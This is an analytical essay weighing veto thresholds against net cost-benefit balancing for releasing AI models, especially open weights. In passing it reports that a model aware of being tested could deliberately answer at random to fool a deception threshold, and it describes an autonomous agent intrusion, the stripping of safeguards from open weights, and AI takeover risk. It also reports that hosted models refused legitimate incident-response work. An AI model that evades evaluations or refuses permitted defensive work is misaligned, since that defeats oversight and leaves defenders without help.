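# Red-Line Vetoes and Net Balancing in AI Model Release Decisions

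## Two ways to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release

When a company finishes training an AI model, someone has to decide who may use it and on what terms. The developer usually makes this release decision, although a government may forbid a release or force a developer to reverse one. The skills that let a model help scientists develop medicines might also let it help terrorists develop toxins, so whoever decides needs a rule for when a model is too dangerous to release.

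A veto rule blocks release if any one risk, such as serious help with biological weapons, exceeds a set limit, whatever the benefits. Under net balancing, the developer weighs all the expected harms against all the expected benefits and releases the model if the benefits are greater. Companies and regulators also mix the two. The choice matters most when a developer plans to let anyone download the model, because nobody can undo that release.

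### From internal use to open weights

A trained model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, defines weights as the parameters that determine a model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different parts of its input. A release decision determines how much access outsiders get to that file.

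At first, outsiders have no access to the model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers often use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else sees them, and that outsiders know little about how companies make that decision. The next stage is hosted access. The weights stay on servers the developer controls, and users reach the model through an app or an API, a connection that lets other software send it requests. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it a little further on their own data.

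The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, which anyone can download, run and modify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, lists Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 as hosted models and Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as open-weight ones. Most developers who publish weights keep the training data and code private, so open-weight models are not quite "open source". That hardly matters for misuse, because the weights are enough to run and retrain the model.

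Hosted release is reversible. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order barring foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had to switch both off for every customer to comply, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), which also disputed the grounds for the order. Less than three weeks later, Fable 5 was widely available again and Mythos 5 had returned for a select group of US organisations with federal approval, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

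In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a language model, WizardLM 2, and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it elsewhere, and Microsoft had no way to shut off those copies. The model "effectively can never be removed from the internet", according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*.

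Some partial remedies remain after a release like that. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a significant barrier to casual misuse, though not to a motivated person who has saved a copy. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Licence terms are also weak. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. National borders don't contain misuse either, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern.

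Hosted access is still not safe. Switching a model off does not undo what people have already done with it. Thieves might also steal the weights and could then remove any safeguards, although as of December 2025 nobody had publicly documented a confirmed case of such theft. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) adds that well-funded adversaries can buy access through intermediaries or distil a hosted model, meaning that they train an imitation on its answers. The developer of a hosted model can still monitor how people use it and stop supplying it.

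Developers can also release a model in stages. Z.AI, a Chinese company, first let vetted security partners evaluate its model GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access and opened an API, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, uses this case to argue that developers must often decide which release channel suits a model, rather than whether to release it. A model that is too dangerous to offer as a download may therefore still be acceptable behind an API.

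*Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes between making a model available and making it accessible. Few people who can download the largest open models have the computing power and expertise to run them. But Tse and colleagues note that one capable team can remove the safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users can then run without doing any of the difficult work themselves.

### What the limit measures

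In safety work, risk means the likelihood of harm combined with its severity. Developers usually assess it one risk domain at a time, such as biological weapons, cyberattack or loss of control over the AI system itself. A risk threshold is a limit stated in terms of likelihood and severity. Older industries have precise thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the US aviation rule that failures preventing continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators regard a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. A threshold for AI might cap, in percentage points, how much a model may raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage.

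Estimates of AI risk are far less reliable than those of aviation engineers, so most AI developers instead set a capability threshold, a limit on what the model can do, such as the ability to give usable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. Evaluators can test for that more easily than they can estimate deaths. But a capability is only a proxy for risk, because it leaves out how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds first, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

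A decision-maker must also choose which quantity to compare with the limit. Uplift is how much using the model increases a person's ability to complete a harmful task. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the developer has applied safeguards. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what existing tools and models already create. Similarly, European transport regulation requires that a new system bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. Because any of these measurements can be wrong, a cautious decision-maker leaves a safety margin between the limit and the highest measured level they will accept.

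Residual risk is especially hard to estimate for open-weight models. A hosted model is protected by filters, monitoring and account bans, but these no longer apply once someone downloads the weights. The only remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo that. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could get out of it through fine-tuning, rather than by how it behaves at release. They also recommend setting the limit lower than for a hosted model.

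### Absolute vetoes, conditional vetoes and balancing

Under an absolute veto, the developer cannot release a model above the limit, even with better safeguards. Some safety regimes outside AI treat a range of risk this way. ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") sets two limits. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable. Between the limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Below the lower limit, the operator need do nothing more.

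A conditional veto lifts once safeguards bring the risk back below the limit. The US standards agency NIST recommends this approach in guidance reproduced in the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025). If a system presents unacceptable risk, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage that risk. Tse and colleagues propose a similar "red zone" for open-weight models, in which the developer suspends or postpones release until a re-evaluation. The condition is harder to meet for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because the safeguards have to survive retraining by strangers. Filtering hazardous material out of the training data is among the most durable safeguards, because users cannot reactivate something the model never learned, though they can still supply the missing information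 from elsewhere.

Under either kind of veto, benefits don't affect the release decision itself, but whoever set the limit may well have considered them. Koessler and colleagues list weighing harms against benefits among the trade-offs that anyone setting a risk threshold has to face. On this view, a veto can still reflect benefits, but they are weighed against harms in advance rather than again for each new model.

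Net balancing reopens it every time. Google's AI principles of 2018 had a version of this for applications with a material risk of harm, promising to proceed "only where we believe that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks". Commey writes the idea as an equation for the social welfare W that follows from a release policy r:

W(r) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) [b_r(t) − H_r(t)] dt − I_r

The term b_r(t) is the flow of benefits at time t, and H_r(t) is the flow of expected harm. The factor e^(−ρt) discounts the future, so a harm ten years away counts for less than the same harm today. I_r is a one-time loss for damage that comes from persistence, mainly because nobody can recall published weights. In the model's baseline, it is zero for controlled access and positive for open weights. A planner calculates W for each policy, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted open weights, and picks the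 policy with the highest W. The equation subtracts the loss from irreversibility as it does other harms and sets no limit on harm, so a large enough benefit can outweigh any finite harm.

Developers can also combine the two approaches by blocking every model above a fixed limit and weighing benefits against risks for the rest. Some add a clause that lets them relax their requirements when a rival has released a comparably risky model.

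### Two invented models

Suppose a regulator could express every effect of a model in billions of dollars a year, weighted by probability. A 1% yearly chance of a $4 trillion catastrophe would count as 40. The regulator sets a limit of 30 on the expected harm in each risk domain and receives two models. All the figures are made up.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Biological harm | 40 | 20 |
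| Cyber harm | 10 | 25 |
| Loss-of-control harm | 0 | 25 |
| Total harm | 50 | 70 |
| Benefits | 120 | 60 |
| Benefits minus harms | +70 | −10 |
| Verdict under a veto rule | Block | Release |
| Verdict under net balancing | Release | Block |

Model A fails the veto on biology alone, and would fail even if its benefits were ten times as large. Under net balancing, it scores +70 and is an easy case for release. Model B stays within the limit in every domain, so a regulator who only applies vetoes has no ground for stopping it. But it does more harm than good, scoring −10, so a regulator who uses net balancing would block it.

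Neither a veto nor balancing is always the stricter rule. A veto rule does not limit total harm. With three domains and a limit of 30 in each, a model can do up to 90 of harm and still pass, even if it has no benefits. With ten domains, the maximum is 300. Balancing does limit the total, but it allows severe harm in a single domain if the benefits are large enough. Model A's biological harm could rise from 40 to nearly 110 before the total stopped being favourable. A limit-then-weigh rule limits harm in each domain and also requires a favourable total, so it blocks both models and gives up the +70 from Model A.

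Definitions can change a verdict as much as the choice of rule. Suppose safeguards cut Model A's biological harm from 40 to 28. That lifts a conditional veto but not an absolute one. With a safety margin of 5, the working limit drops to 25 and the model fails again. If the developer publishes the weights and somebody removes the safeguards, the harm returns to 40 after the decision has been made and can no longer be reversed. If existing models already account for 35 of the original 40, Model A's marginal biological risk is only 5, and it passes comfortably without safeguards.

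Real decision-makers have no such table, and the framework documents that developers publish mostly judge risks one at a time. Ziosi and colleagues found that these documents often omit the criteria for accepting or rejecting a model's overall risk, or leave them implicit. Established risk management has a principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which an adverse risk may be acceptable if the operator has reduced risk elsewhere by at least as much. It is doubtful that this principle carries over to AI, since the harms range from financial losses and deaths to discrimination and the erosion of trust, and may have no common scale. Ziosi and colleagues therefore list as an open problem whether a single unacceptable risk should make a model's overall risk unacceptable.

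## The case for letting one unacceptable risk block release

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, have made the most detailed case for a veto. "Intolerable risks are absolute", they write in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, and they see no benefit that could justify failing to take reasonable steps against such risks. They propose limits, which campaigners usually call red lines, in eight risk domains, from weapons of mass destruction to economic disruption.

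Several arguments support the veto. Some concern the harms themselves and others concern how companies and governments behave under pressure, so a reader can accept some without accepting all of them.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Liability law applies after harm has occurred. A company that sells a faulty heater pays damages, and the prospect of paying makes other companies more careful. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay by supporters of the red-lines campaign, points out that fines and liability cannot deter behaviour that leads to an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The same is largely true of an engineered pandemic, because no developer could compensate millions of victims. The useful time to act is therefore before release.

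This argument is strongest in biology. In July 2026, many technology companies signed a letter defending open-weight models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed with much of it but not with its claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that capable models could let attackers quickly weaponise pandemic-level viruses using widely available materials. Defenders would then have to develop, manufacture and distribute a vaccine, which takes years even when it goes as well as Operation Warp Speed, the US Covid-19 vaccine programme.

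Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and does not want open weights banned. He asks for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release, and thinks testing should also settle whether open models are more dangerous. He doesn't specify which test result should stop a release. Anthropic sells hosted access, which competes with free downloads, but Amodei denies that this explains his position. His argument supports a check before release, and a strict one for biology if the tests confirm his worry.

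Raman and colleagues similarly suggest drawing a firm line earlier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons than for cyberattacks, because software patches are usually cheaper and faster than new physical defences.

Very large harms are also hard to estimate. Raman and colleagues cite a Gryphon Scientific study estimating that accidental laboratory releases could cause a global pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years, killing up to 80 million people. At the highest death toll, that is about 6,000 to 143,000 expected deaths a year, and critics disputed the assumptions behind even that range. If a regulator subtracts such a figure from a model's benefits, the result may depend mostly on which end of the range they pick.

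Uncertainty about harm favours a veto when release is irreversible. A developer that holds a model back can still release it once the estimates improve, but it can't recall weights it has already published. Uncertainty alone wouldn't favour a veto, since the true harm could also be smaller than people fear.

### Small benefits to many people

Suppose a model would save a billion people $100 each, and a regulator values a human life at $10 million. Under net balancing, that $100 billion benefit exactly offsets a 1% chance of an attack that kills a million people. If the model saved each person $101, net balancing would favor release. Supporters of a veto accept this arithmetic, but they don't think any number of small benefits can justify a risk of mass death.

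International law contains precedents for this view. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which prohibit certain risks outright instead of managing them. Under the chemical weapons ban, for example, a government cannot get an exemption to produce nerve gas because production would create jobs.

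The analogy is imperfect because a nerve gas factory has few other uses. Raman and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers made simple modifications to a model built to find new drugs. In less than six hours, it generated 40,000 toxic molecules, including new ones that it predicted to be more toxic than known chemical warfare agents. Banning such a model would also deprive patients of any drugs it could help find.

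A less absolute version of the argument comes from nuclear engineering. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) draws on the work of Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis who distinguished two ways of counting harm. One adds up the total, while the other gives more weight to each successive day that the same person is disabled, so that disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. Starr thought democracies use a mix of the two, while autocracies and military organisations rely too heavily on totals.

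Under the second way of counting, a billion small gains do not simply cancel a million deaths. Starr's method supports giving extra weight to concentrated harms such as catastrophes, but it does not support a veto, because a large enough benefit could still outweigh them.

### Deciding before release day

By the time a developer sees the final test results, it has paid for training, and its customers and investors expect a product. Anyone who wants to release the model can easily find reasons to do so, but a limit fixed months earlier makes those reasons irrelevant. One of the 25 AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". He was discussing limits on AI systems that do AI research, but a limit on biological capabilities would have the same advantage.

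In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries met in London to discuss red lines at a closed session of the Athens Roundtable, an annual meeting on AI and law. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, participants expected governments and companies to evade limits by arguing that winning the AI race against China was in everyone's interest. They proposed holding companies to the limits those companies had already published. They also wanted developers to make tamper-proof records of a model's capabilities and constraints before deployment, so that nobody could quietly change the terms afterwards. Not everyone supported the specific red lines, but there was strong consensus on mandatory testing by independent third parties.

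Fixing a limit in advance achieves less if the company that has to obey it also wrote it, which is Khlaaf and Myers West's central complaint. Starr held that in a democracy technologists should only measure a risk, and society's decision-makers should then choose how much of it to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers now do both, and do the second vaguely. Companies promise that a model won't cause "large-scale catastrophe" without giving a number. By contrast, engineers who build to the strictest standard for industrial safety systems must show that a safety function will fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

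Khlaaf and Myers West write mainly about military AI and dismiss much of the talk of existential risk as speculation, so they would probably disagree with the red-lines campaign about what to limit. Their point about who should set the limits applies whatever the limits cover. In a 2024 survey of AI experts that Raman and colleagues cite, between 51% and 78% agreed that third parties should set the thresholds.

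The campaigners go further in their essay and put the burden of proof on developers. The operator of a nuclear plant must demonstrate an extremely low probability of failure before switching it on, even if nobody yet knows how to build a plant that safe. The campaigners propose the same rule for AI, with the required level of safety based on what humanity needs rather than what developers can manage. They also concede that developers of many current language models probably could not prove that their systems will stay within a red line. Taken literally, this standard would block many ordinary models along with the dangerous ones.

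### A limit that outsiders can check

Outsiders can check a limit on one capability more easily than a developer's claim that benefits exceed harms, because the limit needs only one kind of test, while checking the claim means reconstructing dozens of estimates. Raman and colleagues want thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same access would reach the same verdict.

Their most developed proposal covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and relies on uplift studies. Researchers ask two groups to plan a fictional attack, one using only the internet and the other using the internet and the model. Experts then grade the plans. The risk is intolerable if, at any stage of an attack, the model crosses whichever of these limits applies:

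| What the study measures | Limit on what the model may add |
|---|---|
| An attacker's chance of success | 25 percentage points |
| Accuracy, completeness or a similar quality of the plan | 25 percentage points |
| Progress from novice towards expert performance | Half the gap, if that is at least 10 percentage points |

Suppose novices score 20 out of 100 without the model and experts score 80. On the third measure, the model reaches the limit when it lifts novices to 50. Raman and colleagues chose the halfway point to leave a safety margin, especially for open-weight models. At the time, Anthropic set its equivalent limit where a non-expert reached expert level.

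Whether a model passes also depends on how evaluators treat statistical error. If they measure an uplift of 18 points, with a plausible range of 8 to 28, the average is below a 25-point limit but the top of the range is above it. Raman and colleagues say evaluators should run a larger study when the range includes the limit.

They also warn against using the latest models as the baseline. If each new model scores 10 points above the one before, every release stays within a limit of 25 points above the baseline, even though the third is 30 points above where the series began. They call this a slippery slope and reject this baseline for open-weight releases in particular.

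Most of their other limits are much less precise. In cybersecurity, a model crosses the line if it has enough "expertise and ingenuity" to help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks. For economic disruption, the line is job losses that leave large populations with no means to live. Evaluators could easily disagree about whether a model has crossed either line.

Raman and colleagues propose a numerical threshold for deception, which matters because a model that can fool its evaluators undermines every other limit. They would treat a model as an intolerable risk once it can tell a test from real use at least 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, unless there is strong evidence that it is aligned. They call the 60% figure preliminary because a deceptive model could deliberately answer at random to score 50%.

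Even the limit on weapons advice is hard to define. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and eight co-authors argue in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* that a good red line should be clear, obviously justified and the same everywhere. They admit that a ban on advising about weapons of mass destruction is not clear enough, because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and existing knowledge. The campaigners' essay suggests defining what is definitely acceptable and what is definitely not, then narrowing the grey area case by case.

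More precise definitions create a different problem. One interviewee in *AI Researchers' Views* said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less closely it matches the risk it is meant to capture. An uplift study can show that a model improves written plans by 25 points, but not how many of those plans would work in a laboratory.

### A limit that rivals can share

A company that holds back alone may lose customers to a less cautious rival. If every company observes the same limit, none of them loses its position by being cautious. The campaigners' essay makes the same argument about countries, which might otherwise compete by lowering their standards.

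The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. The organisers describe red lines as the lowest common denominator on which states can agree. Rival governments that disagree about how valuable AI is or who should benefit from it can still agree on red lines because they all want to avoid a pandemic.

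The campaign's best evidence is historical. The United States and the Soviet Union joined the treaties on biological weapons and nuclear proliferation during the Cold War. The later Chemical Weapons Convention created an inspection body that oversaw the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles. The organisers want a similar international body to check AI systems.

The campaign has not endorsed any particular limit, leaving that to scientists and diplomats. It reports that the same six risk domains, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack and loss of control, came up at all of its workshops. That is weaker evidence of consensus than it sounds, since the campaign convened the workshops itself and people can agree on a domain without agreeing where to draw the line.

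Governments have made little progress towards the deadline. In September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would accept no "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Five weeks before the end of the year, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within the next year, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports.

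National laws give negotiators little basis for an international limit on AI capabilities. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that any prohibitions in the jurisdictions it covers mostly apply to uses of AI rather than to what a model can do. Several participants at the Athens Roundtable preferred to apply existing weapons treaties to AI through the courts, which would avoid negotiating a new treaty. So far, the claim that rival states can share a limit on AI capabilities rests on the limits they have agreed on for other technologies.

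### Every limit involves a trade-off

Every model carries some risk, since even a chemistry textbook gives a poisoner some help. A veto therefore needs a limit above zero. A regulator who sets that limit at 25 points instead of 5 has decided that the models in between are worth the extra danger. Critics conclude that supporters of a veto also weigh benefits against harms without admitting it.

Supporters concede much of this. Raman and colleagues say that a limit should not be so low that it catches "anything detectable", partly because that would punish developers for careful testing. They also ask regulators for guidance on weighing benefits against risks that are substantial but not intolerable. Khlaaf and Myers West say that a safety threshold depends on a risk-benefit trade-off that society accepts. Starr proposed a ceiling for nuclear power of 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly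 the everyday risk that people already tolerate.

Supporters of a veto reply that it matters who makes the trade-off and when. A speed limit also trades lives against journey times, but a driver caught speeding can't reopen that question by proving that the trip was important. Similarly, a public body can consider benefits when it sets a limit for AI, and then refuse to reconsider them each time a company wants to release a model.

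This is a good defence of fixed limits, but it gives up the claim that benefits never count. It also makes the veto only as good as the process that set the limit, and a limit can go out of date. Another interviewed researcher said that red lines could hold back useful work if set too early and would be useless if set too late. Raman and colleagues want thresholds that can change with new evidence, but every revision gives developers another chance to argue for a looser limit.

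### The cost of holding a model back

If a model would bring forward a medical treatment by a year, vetoing the model means that patients the treatment would have saved die during that year. Tests of dangerous capabilities don't measure these deaths. The Athens participants raised less dramatic examples, such as children who lose access to individual tutoring and countries that fall behind economically because they are slow to use AI in their infrastructure.

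Supporters can answer that a veto rarely removes all of a model's benefits. A developer that cannot safely publish the weights may still be able to offer hosted access, so the veto removes only the benefits that open weights would have added, which Amodei lists as wider access, stronger competition and more control for customers. The developer can also end a delay later, but it cannot undo an open-weight release.

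The harm from waiting also differs between domains. Raman and colleagues expect AI to become useful for cyberdefence sooner than for defence against biological attack. Withholding a model with strong cyber skills may therefore leave defenders worse off, while withholding one with dangerous biological skills gives up less protection in the short term.

These replies work best for a narrow veto on publishing the weights of models with dangerous biological capabilities, and less well for one that covers all eight of Raman and colleagues' domains. Discrimination and job losses can do severe damage, but they usually build up gradually and governments have other ways to respond. Raman and colleagues partly recognise this, since for harms such as misinformation they suggest restricting particular uses or requiring safeguards before halting development altogether.

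The point about delay also has a limit, because a delayed treatment comes too late for patients who die waiting for it. A supporter of the veto might answer that a pandemic would kill far more people. That may be true, but the answer compares harms with benefits, and an absolute veto is supposed to exclude that comparison.

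## The case for weighing all risks and benefits together

Supporters of net balancing count a death a model would have prevented the same as a death it causes. On this view, a rule that covers only one risk domain can increase total harm. For example, a model might add 20 expected deaths a year from biological misuse but prevent 60 by helping hospitals stop cyberattacks. A regulator with a biological limit of 10 expected deaths a year would block it, resulting in 40 more expected deaths each year than if it were released. The regulator may never find this out, because a biological assessment doesn't cover hospital computers.

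Many people think that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, and a developer could reasonably apply that to its own conduct. A government has less reason to, since it is supposed to protect both the people a release might kill and the people it might save.

Anthropic's safety framework and a 2024 US government report on open weights both use the language of costs and benefits. Tse and colleagues sort the benefits of open weights into four groups: outside scrutiny, easier research, wider adoption, and a broader spread of power over AI. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) offers some support for the research benefit. It concludes that closed models are generally unsuitable for research that evaluates models, compares them or studies their inner workings, partly because developers reveal too little about them.

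The dispute over releasing weights is mainly about models capable enough to be dangerous. For less capable models, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk the decision-maker tolerates. Tse and colleagues cite this passage in support of openness but omit the condition that the model not be dangerous. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) asks for "rigorous cost-benefit analysis" of every weight release, then concludes that publishing a model able to create weapons of mass destruction would be irresponsible. Others have done a similar analysis and reached a different conclusion.

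### Whom a delay affects

Withholding a model buys little safety if attackers soon find a substitute and defenders don't. Commey models this with two groups, well-resourced attackers and scattered defenders, who each obtain a substitute for the withheld model after a random delay. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). Releasing the model immediately therefore adds this much to the group's expected capability at that date:

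ΔC = q e^(−λt)

Here q is how useful the model is to the group. In Commey's illustrative figures, attackers wait about 1.05 years on average for a substitute, and defenders wait about 1.43 years. The chance of still lacking one after a year is 39% for attackers and 50% for defenders. If the model is equally useful to both, release helps the defenders more.

Commey does not conclude that release is better. The result can reverse if a model is much more useful for attack than for defence. Amateur attackers also have almost no other way to get such a model, so a release gives them nearly its full capability.

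Commey compared whole policies by calculating welfare under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with default safeguards were best in 43.6% of the combinations, early access for selected defenders followed by publication in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These percentages depend on which assumptions Commey included, so they are not probabilities. For example, controlled access was best in 7.7% of cases with a narrower range of assumptions and in 32.3% with a wider range.

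Commey also describes a case in which safeguards hindered defenders. In July 2026, an autonomous agent broke into some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. The company's response team wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Hosted commercial models refused because the requests contained real attack commands, so the team completed the analysis with an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, on its own machines.

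A developer that counted only what its model could do for attackers would have missed this harm. But the case doesn't show that defenders need every model to be public. OpenAI traced the intrusion mainly to an internal research model that it was running with reduced safeguards. Commey suggests that emergency responders could keep a vetted private copy of a model, or that hosting companies could unlock their models for identified responders.

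### Greenblatt's calculation

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, responded with a post called *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* He concluded that the benefits of publishing the weights of a model with that ability would probably outweigh the resulting deaths.

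Greenblatt compares publishing such weights with a world in which nobody does and hosted models have good safeguards. He estimates that publication would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year on average, weighting each outcome by its probability. Most of this estimate comes from a small chance of a pandemic on the scale of Covid-19, which he says killed about 30 million people.

Greenblatt values each life at $1 million to $10 million, a range he considers reasonable once it includes the wider economic damage of a pandemic. The expected cost is then $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset that, open weights would have to raise GDP by about 0.1% to 1% compared with hosted access to the same model, and he doubts that they would. On these considerations alone, he would call the release a net harm.

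He then adds the larger, later risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems escape human control and may kill most or all people. He puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 30%. Counting takeover and other causes, he expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity, again as an average over possible outcomes.

Open weights could reduce that risk in two ways. Safety researchers outside the AI companies could retrain the model, examine its internal workings and use versions that don't refuse requests. The public would also see how capable AI had become. Greenblatt acknowledges that outsiders could also use the weights to make AI more powerful, which he thinks would probably be bad. He still judges that the reduction in later risks outweighs the deaths from biological attacks, but he doesn't calculate the size of that reduction.

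### Checking the deaths

A 0.1% yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 30 million people gives 30,000 expected deaths a year, not 100,000. Reaching 100,000 would require an added chance of about 0.33%, or a pandemic that kills 100 million. Greenblatt writes "somewhat more than 0.1%", and he points out that rare, very severe pandemics make up much of the expected harm. Either could explain the difference, but he doesn't show the calculation. He believed his estimate was similar to those of relevant experts, and told a commenter that more formal models existed but were not yet public.

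Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, makes a more detailed estimate and reaches a similar cost from different assumptions. He considers an AI system that enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps them plan an attack. Without new safeguards, he estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or very small group would rise from 0.15% to about 1%. This increase is larger than Greenblatt's, but Righetti expects a much less deadly outbreak, with a central estimate of 2.5 million deaths. He calculates 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, worth about $100 billion at $8.75 million a life. If AI also helped attackers find new viruses, the increase would be 50,000 deaths a year, or $440 billion.

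Righetti's central figures therefore fall within Greenblatt's range in dollars but below his estimate in lives. Righetti's 90% range for total deaths from such attacks is wide, from about 1,200 to 305,000 a year once AI can give both kinds of help.

Surveys of experts have also produced higher probabilities than Greenblatt's. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. But the survey included any epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, so multiplying these percentages by Covid-19's death toll would exaggerate the expected harm.

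However, a laboratory trial did not find that language models made novices more likely to complete the core tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to try. Of those with only the internet, 6.6% finished all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% of those who also had language models from mid-2025, a difference that was not statistically significant. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that forecasters lowered their median estimate of the yearly chance of a large human-caused outbreak from 0.3% to 0.2% after learning the result. They would raise it to 0.7% if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

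The trial suggests that mid-2025 models may have been less dangerous than Greenblatt feared. But his calculation is about a model that does give amateurs significant help, so the trial doesn't refute it.

The table shows how much the cost depends on two uncertain inputs.

| Added yearly chance of a pandemic | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths a year | Cost at $1 million a life | Cost at $10 million a life |
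|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.5 million | 2,500 | $2.5 billion | $25 billion |
| 0.1% | 30 million | 30,000 | $30 billion | $300 billion |
| 0.33% | 30 million | about 100,000 | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
| 0.1% | 100 million | 100,000 | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
| 1% | 30 million | 300,000 | $300 billion | $3 trillion |

According to MIT Sloan, the researchers Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue estimated that AI customers could save about $25 billion a year by switching to open models wherever those offered better value, which gives one available figure for ordinary benefits. A release that brought $25 billion in benefits would at least break even in the first row of the table and produce a net loss in every other row, even before counting the risk of takeover.

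That figure is a rough guide at best. It leaves out both the cost of switching and benefits, such as research, that don't show up as lower prices. It also covers all open models, while a developer deciding whether to release one dangerous model should count only what that model adds. But Nagle and Yue assumed a market of about $35 billion. If it grew tenfold and the proportion saved stayed the same, the saving would be about $250 billion, well inside Greenblatt's range of costs.

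### How much takeover risk would have to fall

Greenblatt's final step is much less sensitive to these numbers. If AI kills 20% of the world's 8.2 billion people in expectation, that is about 1.6 billion deaths. If an open-weight model caused 100,000 deaths a year for five years, its release would have to reduce the expected deaths from AI by 500,000, or about 0.03%, to break even in lives.

A reader can be far less worried about AI than Greenblatt and still accept his verdict. If AI were expected to kill 1% of humanity, the release would need to reduce those deaths by 0.6%. If AI were expected to kill 0.1%, the release would need to reduce them by 6%, which would be a large effect for a single model. Greenblatt says that if he expected governments and companies to handle future risks well, the deaths from publication probably wouldn't be worth it.

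If open weights increase takeover risk by 0.03%, the expected deaths from publication double. Nobody can measure an effect that small, so the decision depends mostly on a judgment about whether open weights raise or lower the risk.

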